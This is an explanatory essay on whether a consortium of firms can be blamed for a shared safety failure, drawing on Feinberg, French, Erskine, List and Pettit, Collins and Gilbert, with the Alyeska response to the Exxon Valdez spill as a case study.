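# Can a group of firms be blamed for a shared safety failure?

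## What a consortium is and what it means to hold one responsible

A consortium is a set of independent firms that run a common project, standard or safety scheme while each keeps its own management. Firms join consortia to split the cost of research, build things too big for any one of them, or agree on technical rules that all will follow. Moral philosophers who study collective responsibility ask whether a group can itself be responsible for a harm, over and above its individual members. This question arises for groups of firms when there is a shared safety failure, which is a harm that their joint scheme, common standard or parallel neglect helped to cause or failed to prevent.

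In a hypothetical case, rival manufacturers A, B and C fund a joint committee that sets one inspection interval for the pressure valves all three sell. A valve bursts before its next inspection is due and causes 100 million in damage. Each firm's managers can truthfully say that their firm did not decide the interval alone. The committee did decide it, but its only money is what the firms pay in. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which the parties together could have prevented the harm but no single one of them seems to be to blame for it.

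The gap does not by itself show that the committee is to blame. In *Group Responsibility*, Christian List (2019) rejects as invalid the argument that groups can be responsible because it would be undesirable for some harms to have no one responsible for them. Morality may allow such gaps. List does think that organised groups can be responsible, but he argues for that on other grounds.

### Causing, paying, being to blame and having to act

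"Who is responsible for the burst valve?" runs together at least four questions, and they can have different answers.

One is about causes. The interval helped to cause the burst if a shorter one would have brought an inspector to the valve in time. Blame requires more than this, since corrosion also helped to cause the burst and nobody blames corrosion. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, listed the requirements in a 1968 paper, since published in Russian as Feinberg (2025), *Коллективная ответственность*. The person's act or omission must have contributed substantially to the harm, the conduct must have been faulty, and the faulty part of the conduct must be what contributed to the harm. Suppose B's delegate slept through the committee's meetings, but a saboteur broke the valve the day after an inspection. The delegate was at fault, but the harm was not his fault. Feinberg calls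 the three requirements together contributory fault.

Liability, the legal duty to pay or repair, can exist without fault. Anyone who blasts with high explosives or keeps wild animals must compensate the people they accidentally hurt, however careful they were. Feinberg also describes a company that insures an employer against a dishonest employee. When the employee embezzles and disappears, the insurer pays, though all the guilt is the employee's. Feinberg concludes that liability can pass from one party to another, for example by contract, but guilt cannot.

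Blame also differs from a bill in a way that matters for the plea that "we did not decide alone". Courts have several formulas for splitting 100 million among the firms. In equal shares each of the three would pay about 33 million, and with a fourth manufacturer on the committee each would pay 25 million. It is much less clear that a fourth member would make A's conduct any better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* reports Michael Zimmerman's example of several people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. He thinks that each of them normally bears full responsibility, because otherwise a culprit could lighten his own share by inviting more friends to push. Many other philosophers scale a person's responsibility to their contribution, but even for them the number of participants matters only so far as it changes what each one contributed.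 So the firms' plea is true, but it excuses them less than it first appears to.

The remaining question is who should shorten the interval or find the other valves that are about to fail. Philosophers call this forward-looking responsibility, whereas backward-looking responsibility concerns praise or blame for what someone did or failed to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), the forward-looking kind has lighter conditions: the agent must be able to act in the world and to take charge of bringing something about, but it doesn't need a "collective mind". The party with the duty also need not have caused the harm. If C owns the only laboratory that can test old valves quickly, there is a good case for giving C the testing, even if A did most to cause the burst. C may reasonably ask, though, whether it is fair that it should bear the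 burden of A's carelessness.

All four questions are about what is true of a party. Holding a party responsible goes further, because it means publicly accusing the party and demanding punishment or repair. People can have good or bad reasons for doing this even when the accusation is accurate.

### From a crowd to a company

Responsibility for one outcome can be shared, meaning that each member of a group bears some for their own part, or collective, meaning that it belongs to the group itself. Marion Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, insists that collective responsibility in the strict sense results from something the group did or failed to do and cannot be divided among its members. On that usage, "A, B and C are all to blame" could be true when "the committee is to blame" is false, and vice versa.

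Whether the second claim even makes sense depends on what sort of group it is about. At one end is the random collection, people who happen to be in the same place or have some feature in common. List imagines a stampede in a town centre, the product of an unforeseeable confluence of pedestrians, in which neither the walkers nor the police nor the local government did anything wrong. He finds nobody responsible there, and the pedestrians are in any case too shapeless a group to be an agent. (Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection can be to blame for failing to organise itself when people need its help.)

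An informal association, such as a coalition of the willing, has a common purpose but no established way of making decisions. The philosopher Larry May describes a related "putative group", which has enough leadership and solidarity to set up a decision procedure but has not done so. An organisation has a procedure that turns its members' views into a group decision, and it stays the same body while members come and go. Stephanie Collins, in *Group duties* (2019), similarly distinguishes combinations, coalitions and collectives, and holds that combinations cannot bear duties. On her view, a duty that we seem to give to "the affluent" is really a series of duties, one for each affluent person.

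Consortia can fall almost anywhere on this range. If firms A, B and C each copy the same inspection interval from an old engineering manual without ever speaking to one another, they are a random collection with a common habit. If they sign a public pledge to inspect valves "regularly", they are an informal association, because they share a stated purpose but have no way to settle what "regularly" means when they disagree, or whether the pledge survives if B leaves. A standing committee with a chair, voting rules and a budget is an organisation, though perhaps a narrow one that can set an interval but not order a recall. A company that the three firms own together, with its own directors, engineers and bank account, is an organisation by any test, even if the owners appoint its board and can cut off its funding.

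The valve committee could fall at several of these points, because the story leaves out how it votes and whether a firm that loses a vote must comply. Those details matter more than its name in placing it. It helps to ask whether any real consortium can settle a matter when its members disagree, and whether the settlement lasts when its members change.

Unlike the crowds and clubs that most of the philosophical literature discusses, consortia have members that are themselves organisations. When A's managers plead that A did not decide alone, they assume that A can make decisions. Anyone who accepts the plea on those terms cannot then reject blame for the committee on the ground that groups never decide anything. They have to identify some difference between A's board and the committee, and there may well be one. A thorough sceptic could instead treat "A decided" as shorthand for what certain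 managers did, and treat the committee's decisions the same way.

### From German guilt to corporate blame

The modern debate began with the question of whether the German people as a whole were responsible for Nazi crimes. Karl Jaspers, in *The Question of German Guilt*, argued that those who stand by while their fellows do evil bear a "metaphysical guilt" for belonging to such a community without resisting it. H. D. Lewis, in *Collective Responsibility* (1948), called collective responsibility barbarous and thought no ethical principle more certain than that people are morally responsible only for their own conduct. Hannah Arendt objected on more practical grounds in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), her reply to Feinberg. She recalled that the post-war cry "We are all guilty" had mostly helped the people who really were guilty. "Where all are guilty, nobody is," she wrote. She agreed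 with Feinberg that people can be liable for things they did not do, and that guilt is strictly personal.

The Vietnam War and the American civil rights movement made the question pressing again, and Feinberg presented his paper in December 1968 at a symposium of the American Philosophical Association. David Cooper's *Collective Responsibility*, also from 1968, argued that statements such as "the team is responsible for its own defeat" cannot be reduced to statements about the players. Corporate scandals then drew attention to business, and from the 1980s philosophers such as Peter French argued that a corporation can be to blame independently of its staff.

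### Feinberg's four arrangements

Feinberg showed that people who talk about group responsibility may mean any of four different arrangements. The valve case can be told to fit each.

Under **liability without fault**, the whole group answers for what one member did. Early English law placed each man in a group of neighbours who vouched for his conduct, and if they failed to produce him to answer a charge, each paid a fine. Feinberg thought the system fair for its time, because it was public, people expected it, and neighbours who worked side by side could keep an eye on one another. He did not think criminal law could return to it, but he found joint liability quite natural in business partnerships, where members share risks and gains. A consortium agreement that made B and C help pay for A's bad valves would be of this type. The difficulty is solidarity, which for Feinberg involves mutual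 interests, affection and a common fate. Rivals have little affection for one another, although they may well share a fate if a burst valve from A frightens customers away from B and C. B and C would also need some real control over A's workmanship before the arrangement looked fair.

Sometimes every member has the same fault, but it does harm in only one case. Feinberg's example is the partygoer who drinks, drives home at his usual high speed and hits a pedestrian. Many others do the same and get home safely. Feinberg says the driver is guilty of more than they are, but not necessarily more guilty. Similarly, all three manufacturers might neglect to keep records of cracked valves, while only A's customer runs the equipment at a pressure high enough to expose the neglect. The law would leave B and C alone because courts have no good way to establish what people would have done in circumstances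 that never arose, a reason Feinberg accepts. Private critics are free to think as badly of B as of A. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees with Feinberg and holds that only the driver who caused the accident is morally responsible for it, though it concedes that others may be just as blameworthy. The dispute is mostly over whether "responsible" requires an actual harm.

Under **contributory fault in every member**, group responsibility is simply the sum of what the members did. Feinberg describes a thousand good swimmers on a beach who all ignore a drowning man. Traditional common law made none of them liable, partly from fear that under a general duty to rescue, so many people would swim out that they would get in each other's way. Feinberg found that argument insincere, since each swimmer need only try to help if not enough others have already set out. He would have let the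 man's widow sue whichever swimmer was richest. He also describes a bank robbery in which one friend approves the plan, another lends a gun, a third drives and an uncle shelters the robbers afterwards. All are guilty of the robbery, in different capacities. An acquaintance who notices the robbers' bulging pockets outside the bank and prefers not to get involved is not legally guilty of anything, but Feinberg thinks him a kind of moral accomplice.

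On a committee, one delegate might propose the long interval because it is cheap, another might supply flattering test results, and a third might have doubts but keep quiet. Feinberg would weigh each delegate's initiative, authority and share of the gains, and the importance of their task, though he admits that the weighing is rough.

**Fault in the group and in no particular member.** Later writers have disputed this arrangement the most. In Feinberg's example, one armed man robs a carriage full of train passengers. If they had rushed him together, they would have overpowered him, with perhaps one or two of them hurt. Nobody can fairly demand that heroism of any single passenger, so none is at fault, but Feinberg finds a fault in how the group was organised, or in its lack of any organisation. In the valve version, every delegate reads the reports that reach his desk and acts sensibly on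 them, but nobody has the job of comparing the three firms' reports, and the pattern is visible only when they are compared.

A weakness of this version is that the passengers never had the chance to design their group, whereas A, B and C designed theirs. If the firms set up a committee in which no one compares reports, that looks like contributory fault by the firms, and the supposedly separate fault of the group disappears. Another of Feinberg's stories is a better analogy for a consortium. A philosophy department lets a student go ahead with his thesis because two professors volunteer to supervise it. One leaves, the other dies, no one else is willing, and the department breaks its promise although no remaining member ever made one. A long-lived committee whose founders have all left could be in the same position.

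Feinberg warns that even when the fault belongs to the group alone, the penalty also falls on its members, because what harms a group harms its members. If a court ordered the valve committee to pay 100 million, the money would come from A, B and C.

Discussions of business still consider the fourth arrangement because of a ferry disaster. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, Townsend Thoresen. Yet, as List recounts, the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm, and since they did not treat the company itself as a possible culprit, they in effect treated the deaths as bad luck. An individualist accepts that outcome once each person's responsibility has been assessed, while a collectivist wants to hold the company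 responsible too. In a consortium, the joint body that stands above several companies is a further candidate for responsibility.

Philosophers have defended four main views of whether a consortium can be responsible. The first is that only organised bodies with their own procedures for forming and acting on judgements can be blamed, so a jointly owned company may qualify, but firms that have only signed a pledge do not. The second is that firms that decide or commit themselves together can be to blame as a group, even with less structure. The third is that firms can have duties in common, and be responsible for neglecting them, without forming a group agent. The fourth and most sceptical view is that only the member firms, or only the people inside them, are responsible.

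## The view that only organised bodies can be blamed

Defenders of this view agree with the sceptics that a crowd cannot weigh reasons or keep a promise, so there is nothing to blame beyond the people in it. But they think a company differs from a crowd in a morally important way, and that some consortia are like companies in this respect while others are like crowds.

### French on crowds and companies

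French took two words from geology to mark the difference. An aggregate is just a collection of people, while a conglomerate is an organisation whose identity is more than the identities of the people in it. Three sales directors waiting for the same flight are an aggregate, and if one goes home, the other two are a different aggregate. Manufacturer B is a conglomerate, so it could replace its whole staff over thirty years and still be the same company, with the same debts and promises to keep.

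French concluded that conglomerates are members of the moral community with the same standing as human beings. One can accept much of his argument without accepting this conclusion. List, for instance, thinks that organised groups can be responsible but is reluctant to conclude that they should therefore have their own rights.

According to French, a corporation can act intentionally because it has a corporate internal decision structure, which organises its personnel to exercise its power over its ventures and interests. The structure consists of a chart of positions, which fixes who reports to whom and who may approve what, and a set of rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's. If an engineer at A writes a memo calling the inspection interval too long, that is his opinion. But if A's policy is that the safety chief's signature turns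 such a memo into an order to the factories, A has decided once she signs. Even if she signed mainly to embarrass a colleague, A's reason for the order is the one given in the memo.

The same test applies to the valve committee. If three delegates agree on a two-year interval in a hotel bar, the committee has not set that interval until they vote for it in session, under its rules.

Critics have objected that French's distinction is one of degree, that some aggregates also show signs of moral personhood, and that placing a real group on one side or the other takes a further practical judgement. They are right, and consortia are hard to place because they may have a chart of officers but no rules, or rules that an annoyed member can ignore. But a company with a board and ten thousand staff is still a different kind of thing from a queue, even though some groups fall in between.

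### Erskine's five criteria

Toni Erskine, a theorist of international relations, has offered a more detailed test of which bodies in world politics can have duties. In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) defines a moral agent as one that can deliberate, reflect on its actions and their probable outcomes, evaluate its reasons and act on the result. Such an agent need not be good, but others can reasonably expect it to understand a moral demand.

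Erskine, in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*, her 2014 article, holds that a group is an institutional moral agent if it has:

1. an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities;
2. a decision-making structure that can commit the group to a course different from the positions of some or all of its members;
3. mechanisms for turning group decisions into action;
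4. an identity over time;
5. a conception of itself as a unit, so that it is not merely a category that outsiders have drawn up.

She adds that the group needs enough independence from other agents to perform the action in question. On her account, most states meet these conditions, as do many organisations of states, including the UN and perhaps NATO.

Erskine's hard case is the coalition of the willing, such as the states that the United States led into Iraq in 2003. Such coalitions are self-selected, form to deal with one crisis, and act outside the control of any formal organisation their members belong to. She finds that they fall short on four of the five counts. People attach great importance to which states have joined, which suggests that the coalition has little identity beyond its list of members. It has no established way of making decisions. Its members bargain, often behind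 a leading state, and cannot turn a proposal into a decision that binds a member who disagrees. Without a way to make joint decisions, the coalition as a whole cannot act on them, although each member can carry out its own decisions and may choose to follow the leader's instructions. The coalition is also temporary by definition. It usually does not exist when the crisis begins, so nobody can have given it a duty to respond, and nobody can blame it for neglecting one.

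Erskine treats the criteria as matters of degree, and she allows that a coalition has some continuity once it has formed. The members of the 1999 Kosovo coalition, for example, had long-standing ties through other alliances. She still concludes that a coalition cannot bear duties or blame, and that its member states must bear both.

A coalition easily meets the criterion of self-conception. This criterion excludes groups such as "the affluent", which an economist can define without the members knowing. The states in a coalition chose to join, and they have openly committed themselves to a common goal and to acting together. Almost any voluntary association would meet the criterion for the same reasons. If A, B and C publish a pledge under a shared logo and write "we" throughout, they have met this criterion and perhaps none of the others. The use of "we" is therefore weak evidence that a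 consortium can be blamed, though it is often the easiest evidence to find.

### How a vote can produce a decision that most members reject

French and Erskine both assume that an organisation can take a position that is not just its members' positions added up. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton denied this. He held that saying a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members do. Christian List and Philip Pettit use a case with only three voters to argue that this cannot be right in general.

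Suppose the valve committee has agreed to recall a valve if the valve is likely to fail and a failure would injure people. The three firms judge as follows.

| | Likely to fail? | Would failure injure people? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each firm is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it accepts both conditions for a recall and rejects the recall. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges, and Pettit (2003) generalised it to other kinds of groups in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*.

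The committee can avoid this inconsistency in two obvious ways. It can vote on the recall alone, in which case there is no recall, and it should not record answers on the two conditions because they would conflict with that decision. Or it can vote on the two conditions and let the answer follow from them, which List calls the premise-based procedure. The committee is then committed to a recall that B and C, two of its three members, oppose.

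Another way of counting votes does not help if the committee looks only at how many firms accept a statement and applies the same rule to every statement. One firm accepts "recall" and two accept "do not recall". The committee must adopt exactly one of these, so its rule must give different results for one supporter and for two. But each condition has two supporters while "recall" has one, and to be consistent the committee must adopt the recall if and only if it adopts both conditions. The rule must therefore also give the same result for one supporter and for two, which is a contradiction.

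List and Pettit proved a general theorem of this kind in 2002, and List and Franz Dietrich later proved a version that does not assume all voters count equally. Roughly, if a group must always reach complete and consistent judgements on certain connected questions, and no single member dictates them, it cannot settle every question by the members' views on that question alone. The problem is easy to miss because the questions may come up months apart. A committee could vote on the failure rate in January and on injuries in March, then find in June that those votes already imply an answer on whether to order a recall.

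Pettit infers that a group that keeps its judgements consistent is an agent distinct from its members, which goes further than the theorem does. He grants that the members produce all of the group's attitudes, and a sceptic can reply that the recall is simply what A, B and C did together when they adopted the premise-based rule. The argument also does not apply to a committee that votes on recalls, gives no reasons and never has to make its decisions consistent with one another, because that committee's position is just the result of its members' votes. But the argument does refute Quinton's claim as a general account of what groups believe, and the claim fails for the consortia that matter most here, those that publish their reasons and have to stand by them.

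It also changes how blame can fall, because a committee can make an error that no single firm made. Suppose the committee votes directly on the recall and rejects it by two to one, and the valve then bursts and hurts someone. B voted against the recall because it thought a failure would be harmless, and C because it thought a failure was unlikely. Each was wrong about one condition but voted sensibly given its mistake. The committee, though, had a majority for each condition and still did nothing.

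Pettit's own example goes further, because nobody supports the outcome. The employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so every worker is personally against the sacrifice. But a majority thinks each condition is met, so the sacrifice goes through. When the spouses of the poorer workers complain, each worker can truthfully say that he was against it. Pettit thinks the spouses can blame only the company.

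He assumes that the workers could not have foreseen what their procedure would do. That is plausible on a shop floor, but less so for three manufacturers with legal departments that sit on the same committee for years and could ask for a final review of any result. If the firms did foresee what their procedure would do, blaming the committee would not excuse them.

### Pettit's three conditions

Being an agent is not enough to be open to blame. By List's minimal definition of agency even a thermostat can count as an agent, since it registers the temperature, has a target and acts to reach it. Pettit thinks that someone is fit to be held responsible for a choice when three things are true:

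- they are an autonomous agent facing a choice between something good or right and something bad or wrong;
- they have the understanding and the evidence to judge which is which;
- they have enough control to choose on the basis of that judgement.

He notes that these conditions resemble those for serious sin in some Christian catechisms, namely grave matter, full knowledge and full consent. He takes each to be necessary and assumes that together they are sufficient.

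The voting argument is meant to show that a group can be an autonomous agent. Pettit reasons that a group can also make moral judgements, because it can form a view on any proposition its members can put forward and vote on, including "this would be wrong". The exception is a group whose constitution keeps such questions off the agenda. If a valve committee were allowed to discuss only metal fatigue, its members would have to change the rules before it could consider injuries. Pettit is not much troubled by this, because he expects few groups to restrict themselves in this way and thinks it a serious design fault to let them. But consortia may be more likely than companies to do so, since rivals who are wary of one another have a motive to keep the joint body's remit narrow. List would legally require powerful groups to prove that they have suitable procedures before they receive a charter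 or licence.

Of the conditions for blame, control has worried people longest. Pope Innocent IV argued in 1246 that nobody could excommunicate a corporate body, and Thomas Aquinas agreed. Whatever a group does, some individuals do deliberately. If they control the action, the group seems to have no control left.

Pettit answers with the analogy of a flask of boiling water. The flask cracks when one molecule strikes the glass hard enough to break it. The boiling is also relevant to the crack, because it made it more or less inevitable that some molecule would do this. It did not push the molecule, since it consists in the motion of that molecule and all the others. In the same way, a group can arrange its affairs so that somebody will carry out a decision and somebody else will step in if the first person fails. The group then controls whether the act is done, and the individual controls whether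 he is the one who does it, so both can be to blame.

Suppose a consortium's committee votes for a recall and B refuses to send out the notices. If the committee has staff who can write to B's customers, or a contract it can enforce, the recall will probably happen anyway. Otherwise the recall depends on B, and the committee controls very little. The committee might then fairly be blamed for what it concluded, but not for the valves that stayed in use.

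*Five elements of group agency* (2023), a more recent statement of Pettit's view, puts more weight on speech. A group agent must pursue its goals flexibly, and its members must follow the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, so that the group can make commitments and honour them. The valve committee's premise-based procedure is a plausible example of a constructed voice, since it can produce an answer that most of the firms would not have given. A group that can make commitments can also break them, as a consortium did in Alaska.

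### Alyeska and the *Exxon Valdez*

The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company operates the pipeline that carries crude oil from Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's northern coast, to tankers at the port of Valdez. Oil companies formed Alyeska after the discovery of the Prudhoe Bay field in 1968. The book chapter *1989* lists seven owners: BP Exploration, ARCO, Exxon, Mobil, Amerada Hess, Phillips and Union.

Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which had just left the Alyeska terminal, ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound. *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Skinner and Reilly 1989), a report to the President by two senior federal officials, compared what followed with Alyeska's own contingency plan, which Alaskan law required and the state had approved. In the plan, Alyeska undertook to direct the cleanup of spills from tankers carrying the pipeline's oil through the Sound,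 so that the government would not need to take over. It set a five-hour target for the initial response. It also worked through a hypothetical spill of 8.4 million gallons in the Sound and estimated that about half of the oil would be recovered at sea.

The real spill was somewhat larger, at over 10 million gallons. The first equipment to control it arrived after more than ten hours. Alyeska's oil barge was damaged and had no certificate to receive oil. A critique of an earlier exercise had pointed out that Alyeska's coordinator needed to be at the site of a spill to direct the work, but on the day he did not go out with the Coast Guard. On 25 March Exxon took over the response under its own plan, and Alyeska failed to tell the state promptly that it had handed over control. Skinner and Reilly concluded that Alyeska "was not prepared to respond to this spill".

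Alyeska does well on Erskine's criteria. It had its own name, president and staff, and it would have remained Alyeska if Phillips had sold its share. Its chain of command for spills ran from response teams up to an oil spill coordinator who could call in more resources. It has also lasted, and its *Emergency Preparedness & Response* page describes the spill plans it still prepares for state regulators. As for its conception of itself, Marine Link's *Alyeska Head Touts Post-Exxon Valdez Spill Reforms* (1999) quotes Alyeska's president telling an Anchorage audience, "We're not the company that we were 10 years ago." He meant that it had improved, but the remark makes sense only if the same company had done badly in 1989. Federal accident investigators also treated Alyeska as a body with duties, addressing NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990) to its president.

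Alyeska could turn decisions into action, even though it used that capacity badly in its response. It had people and equipment at the terminal and could have kept a certified barge ready. On Pettit's conditions, it faced a choice that mattered morally, and it had the evidence from its own imaginary spill and the critiques of its exercises. Whether it had enough control is uncertain, because large purchases may have depended on money from the owners. If the owners had refused to pay for better equipment, some of the blame would shift to them, but their refusal would not excuse the uncertified barge or a coordinator who stayed ashore.

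Alyeska was to blame for only part of the disaster, since it was Exxon's ship that hit the reef. About 10.1 million gallons escaped in the first five hours, so most of the oil would already have been in the water when responders arrived, even if Alyeska had met its response target exactly. Skinner and Reilly also thought the skimmers and booms then in use in the United States could not handle a spill of this size. By Feinberg's test of contributory fault, the delay makes Alyeska to blame only for the damage that faster work could have prevented. Its larger fault may have been the plan itself. Alyeska had told the state that it could recover half of such a spill, and Skinner and Reilly thought the contingency plans had arguably encouraged a dangerous complacency.

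Alyeska had promised to lead the response, but Exxon bore most of the cost because its ship had spilled the oil. Alaskan law required the spiller to clean up, and in its own plan Exxon Shipping had accepted responsibility for the cleanup and for claims when one of its vessels spilled oil in American waters.

### Why people still blamed the owners

Even if Alyeska was a moral agent in its own right, its owners did not escape blame for its failure, partly because Exxon had faults of its own. Exxon's ship caused the spill, and its response plan was not specific to any location, had no proper equipment list and did not mention Alyeska's plan. Alaskan officials complained that when Exxon took over the response, it had no organisation in Valdez and had to rely on Alyeska's equipment. Exxon would have been blamed for all this even if it had never owned a share in Alyeska.

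ARCO, Mobil and the others had no ship on the reef, so any blame for them has to come through Alyeska. Erskine and Pettit both insist that blaming a group does not remove its members' responsibility, because agents at several levels can be at fault at once. List describes roles through which people can be responsible for what a group agent does, and two of them fit the owners, who had designed Alyeska and had authority over it. He adds that people are responsible only so far as they played these roles knowingly and voluntarily. An owner that had read the critiques of the exercises and declined to pay for improvements would have a weak defence, while an owner with a small share that had relied in good faith on a state-approved plan would have a reasonable one.

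Pettit compares a group's designers to parents, whose influence on a child's habits does little to reduce the grown child's responsibility. The comparison makes a consortium's owners look less responsible than they are, because parents eventually stop paying the bills and giving instructions, while firms that own a joint company usually continue to do both. Pettit also says that members who stay in a group without protesting are complicit in what it does. That sounds harsh for an employee who needs the job, but it is fairer to Mobil, which had engineers who could understand a spill plan and lawyers who could put an objection in writing.

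## The view that firms which decide or commit together can be blamed as a group

Alyeska had a president, a staff and a chain of command. Many consortia have none of these. Their members negotiate a decision, and each member carries it out with its own staff. By Erskine's criteria, only the members of such a group can be blamed, not the group itself.

Two philosophers propose different, less demanding tests. Stephanie Collins agrees with Erskine that a group needs some way of making decisions, but she thinks ordinary bargaining is enough. Margaret Gilbert asks whether the parties have committed themselves to one another. A group can pass one test and fail the other. Firms might bargain to a result that each feels free to drop next month, and two friends can commit to taking a walk together without bargaining.

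### The general nobody wanted most

Collins replied to Erskine in *Are "Coalitions of the Willing" Moral Agents?* (2014), a short piece on the website of *Ethics & International Affairs*, the journal that had published Erskine's article. She imagines that the United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey form a coalition to intervene in Syria and must reach a consensus on which officer will lead the operation. They rank the candidates as follows.

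| | United States | Saudi Arabia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gen. Washington | Gen. Riyadh | Gen. Ankara |
| Second choice | Gen. Texas | Gen. Texas | Gen. Texas |
| Third choice | Riyadh or Ankara | Washington or Ankara | Washington or Riyadh |

In Collins's example, the states negotiate and give their reasons, but none changes its preferences. Each grudgingly accepts General Texas, whose badly thought-out orders get many soldiers and civilians killed. Collins also supposes that the states could reasonably have foreseen how the general would behave.

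Texas himself is partly to blame. Each state can truthfully say that it preferred another leader and would not have appointed him if it had been choosing alone. This is the valve makers' plea that "we did not decide alone", and Collins accepts it. If no state made the appointment separately, the three made it as a group, so the coalition is to blame for it.

Collins thinks this affects who should be punished. If the coalition itself can be blamed, its critics could demand its reform or break-up, or shame it under its own name. If only the states can be blamed, critics have to shame them one by one, which Collins thinks would misfire because the need for a single decision had left each state so little choice.

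The example is weaker than Pettit's story of the workers' pay, because counting the states' preferences also leads to General Texas. Saudi Arabia and Turkey both prefer him to Washington, and he also beats Riyadh and Ankara two to one. Even Quinton, who has doubts about group opinions, could accept "the coalition chose Texas".

Consensus also gave each state a veto. Collins has each of them say that, given what the others wanted, it was "either Gen. Texas or nothing", but each could have chosen nothing. Unlike a committee member outvoted two to one, each state could have stopped the decision. So each made its own decision to agree, and if the general's failings were foreseeable, it agreed to a foreseeable disaster. How bad that was depends on what would have happened if it had refused, which Collins leaves open. Accepting a poor general might be reasonable if a massacre would otherwise have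 gone ahead, but it would be hard to excuse if the alternative was another week of talks.

The coalition can still be blamed despite the veto, because a group and its members can be to blame for the same thing, and only the three states together could have appointed someone better. But the veto does undermine what Collins says about punishment, since it would not be inappropriate to shame the United States for agreeing to General Texas.

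### Whether bargaining is a procedure

Collins thinks Erskine's case against coalitions of the willing rests on the claim that they decide only informally, and she considers what might be wrong with that.

One worry is that a coalition cannot adopt a position that differs from its members' positions. Collins replies that the coalition did so when it chose Texas. Whether this answers the worry depends on what counts as a position. Texas was nobody's first choice, but every state accepted Texas. Erskine's argument is stronger, because Erskine seems to have in mind a decision that binds a member who still says no.

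Another worry is that the group's decisions do not bind its members. Collins thinks it does not matter whether they are legally binding, because a theory of which groups can be blamed is supposed to guide the law and cannot defer to it. She also rejects the claim that the members are not committed, since coalition states are about as committed as the members of any group agent, fairly firmly but not unconditionally.

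Erskine counts states as moral agents, although they settle many things by negotiation and nobody can predict the exact wording of a statute from what each legislator wants it to say. So a group of firms that decides by negotiation may also be a moral agent, even if the same starting positions could lead to different outcomes on different days.

Collins complains that Erskine never says what makes a procedure formal. This is a little unfair, since Erskine mentions codified rules and established practices for arriving at policies. The comparison with legislatures also hides one reason those rules matter. Legislators argue over the wording of a law, but then they vote, and the losers are still bound by the result. In the Syria coalition, the argument ends only when nobody objects any more, and it can start again whenever somebody does.

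That weakness matters less for blame over a past choice. The three states did appoint Texas, even though any of them could have reopened the question. It matters more if the coalition is supposed to have a duty to act next year, since any member could stall it. Collins's argument therefore supports blame better than it supports lasting duties. Erskine grants that coalitions have something like a capacity for purposive action, and that it must make some moral difference if states can achieve together what none could achieve alone. She thinks the difference lies in what the member states owe.

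### Joint commitment

Gilbert (2011), in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, explains that a joint commitment takes two or more wills to create. A personal decision, such as deciding to go swimming tomorrow, gives a person a reason to act, but she can get rid of that reason by changing her mind. Parties become jointly committed once each has openly shown the others that it is ready to be committed with them, and it is out in the open that all have done so. In one of Gilbert's examples, two arsonists in a dry Californian valley become jointly committed when Jim suggests setting a fire and Jack says "Great idea!"

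They are committed to having the goal "as a body", which means coordinating to imitate, as best they can, a single person who has it. Jack need not personally want a fire. People can also commit to believing something as a body, whatever each thinks in private. Such commitments can develop gradually among people who never meet. Parties can also jointly authorise someone to make further commitments for them. If Jim tells Jack to decide where they go next, and Jack later says they will stop in five minutes, both are committed to stopping. A consortium with a standing committee could work in the same way.

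Gilbert (1993) argues in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* that the two parties' obligations in an agreement begin together and end together, so an agreement can't be an exchange of promises, as the usual theory holds. Suppose Mike and Jane agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. If these were two promises, Mike's would bind him as soon as he made it, before Jane had answered, and Jane's would still bind her if he failed to turn up at three.

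So no party can withdraw from a joint commitment without the agreement of all the others, whereas a person can cancel a personal decision alone. A party that ignores the commitment breaks it without cancelling it. Gilbert does allow that the parties may have consented in advance to one of them withdrawing, which would cover a consortium agreement with a notice period.

She also wrote in 1993 that when one party breaks a joint commitment, it is broken for everyone and no longer binds anyone. That fits Mike and Jane, but not a safety standard with twenty members. If one member cheated, the other nineteen would be released from their obligations to one another, though they would probably think those obligations still held.

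Joint commitment also explains who may complain. If Beth and Mary are out for a walk together and Mary starts to draw ahead, Beth can tell her to slow down and rebuke her if she does not. They have bound each other to the commitment, so each owes it to the other to keep it. A passer-by lacks this standing to complain. Beth would still have it if a rebuke would make Mary seriously ill, though she should then keep quiet.

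Gilbert does not think these obligations have to be moral ones. Jack can insist that a wavering Jim go through with the arson, although Jim ought not to. Forced agreements also create these obligations. A man who agrees to marry a woman while her father points a shotgun at him has really agreed, though he may have every reason to break his word. The valve makers' agreement is therefore a poor excuse for keeping to a dangerous interval, because the danger was a much stronger reason to break the agreement than any reason it gave them to comply.

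### How "we" can be to blame

Gilbert's conditions for group blame are that we did something horrible, nobody forced us, and we knew or should have known it was horrible. "We did it" means that we were jointly committed to a goal and enough of us acted on that commitment to achieve it. "We knew" means that we were jointly committed to believing as a body that it was horrible.

On this account, a group can be to blame even when some or all of its members are not. Jack may have agreed to the fire because he knew Jim would attack him, and quite likely kill him, if he refused. Jim may have been under threat from someone else. If they never mention the threats to each other, they do not believe as a group that they have no choice, so the group lacks the excuse that each man has. A leader may also commit a group to something barbaric when some members voted against him and do not know what he has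 ordered. Gilbert also insists that "we did it" does not clear anyone, and that each member's guilt depends on that member's own circumstances.

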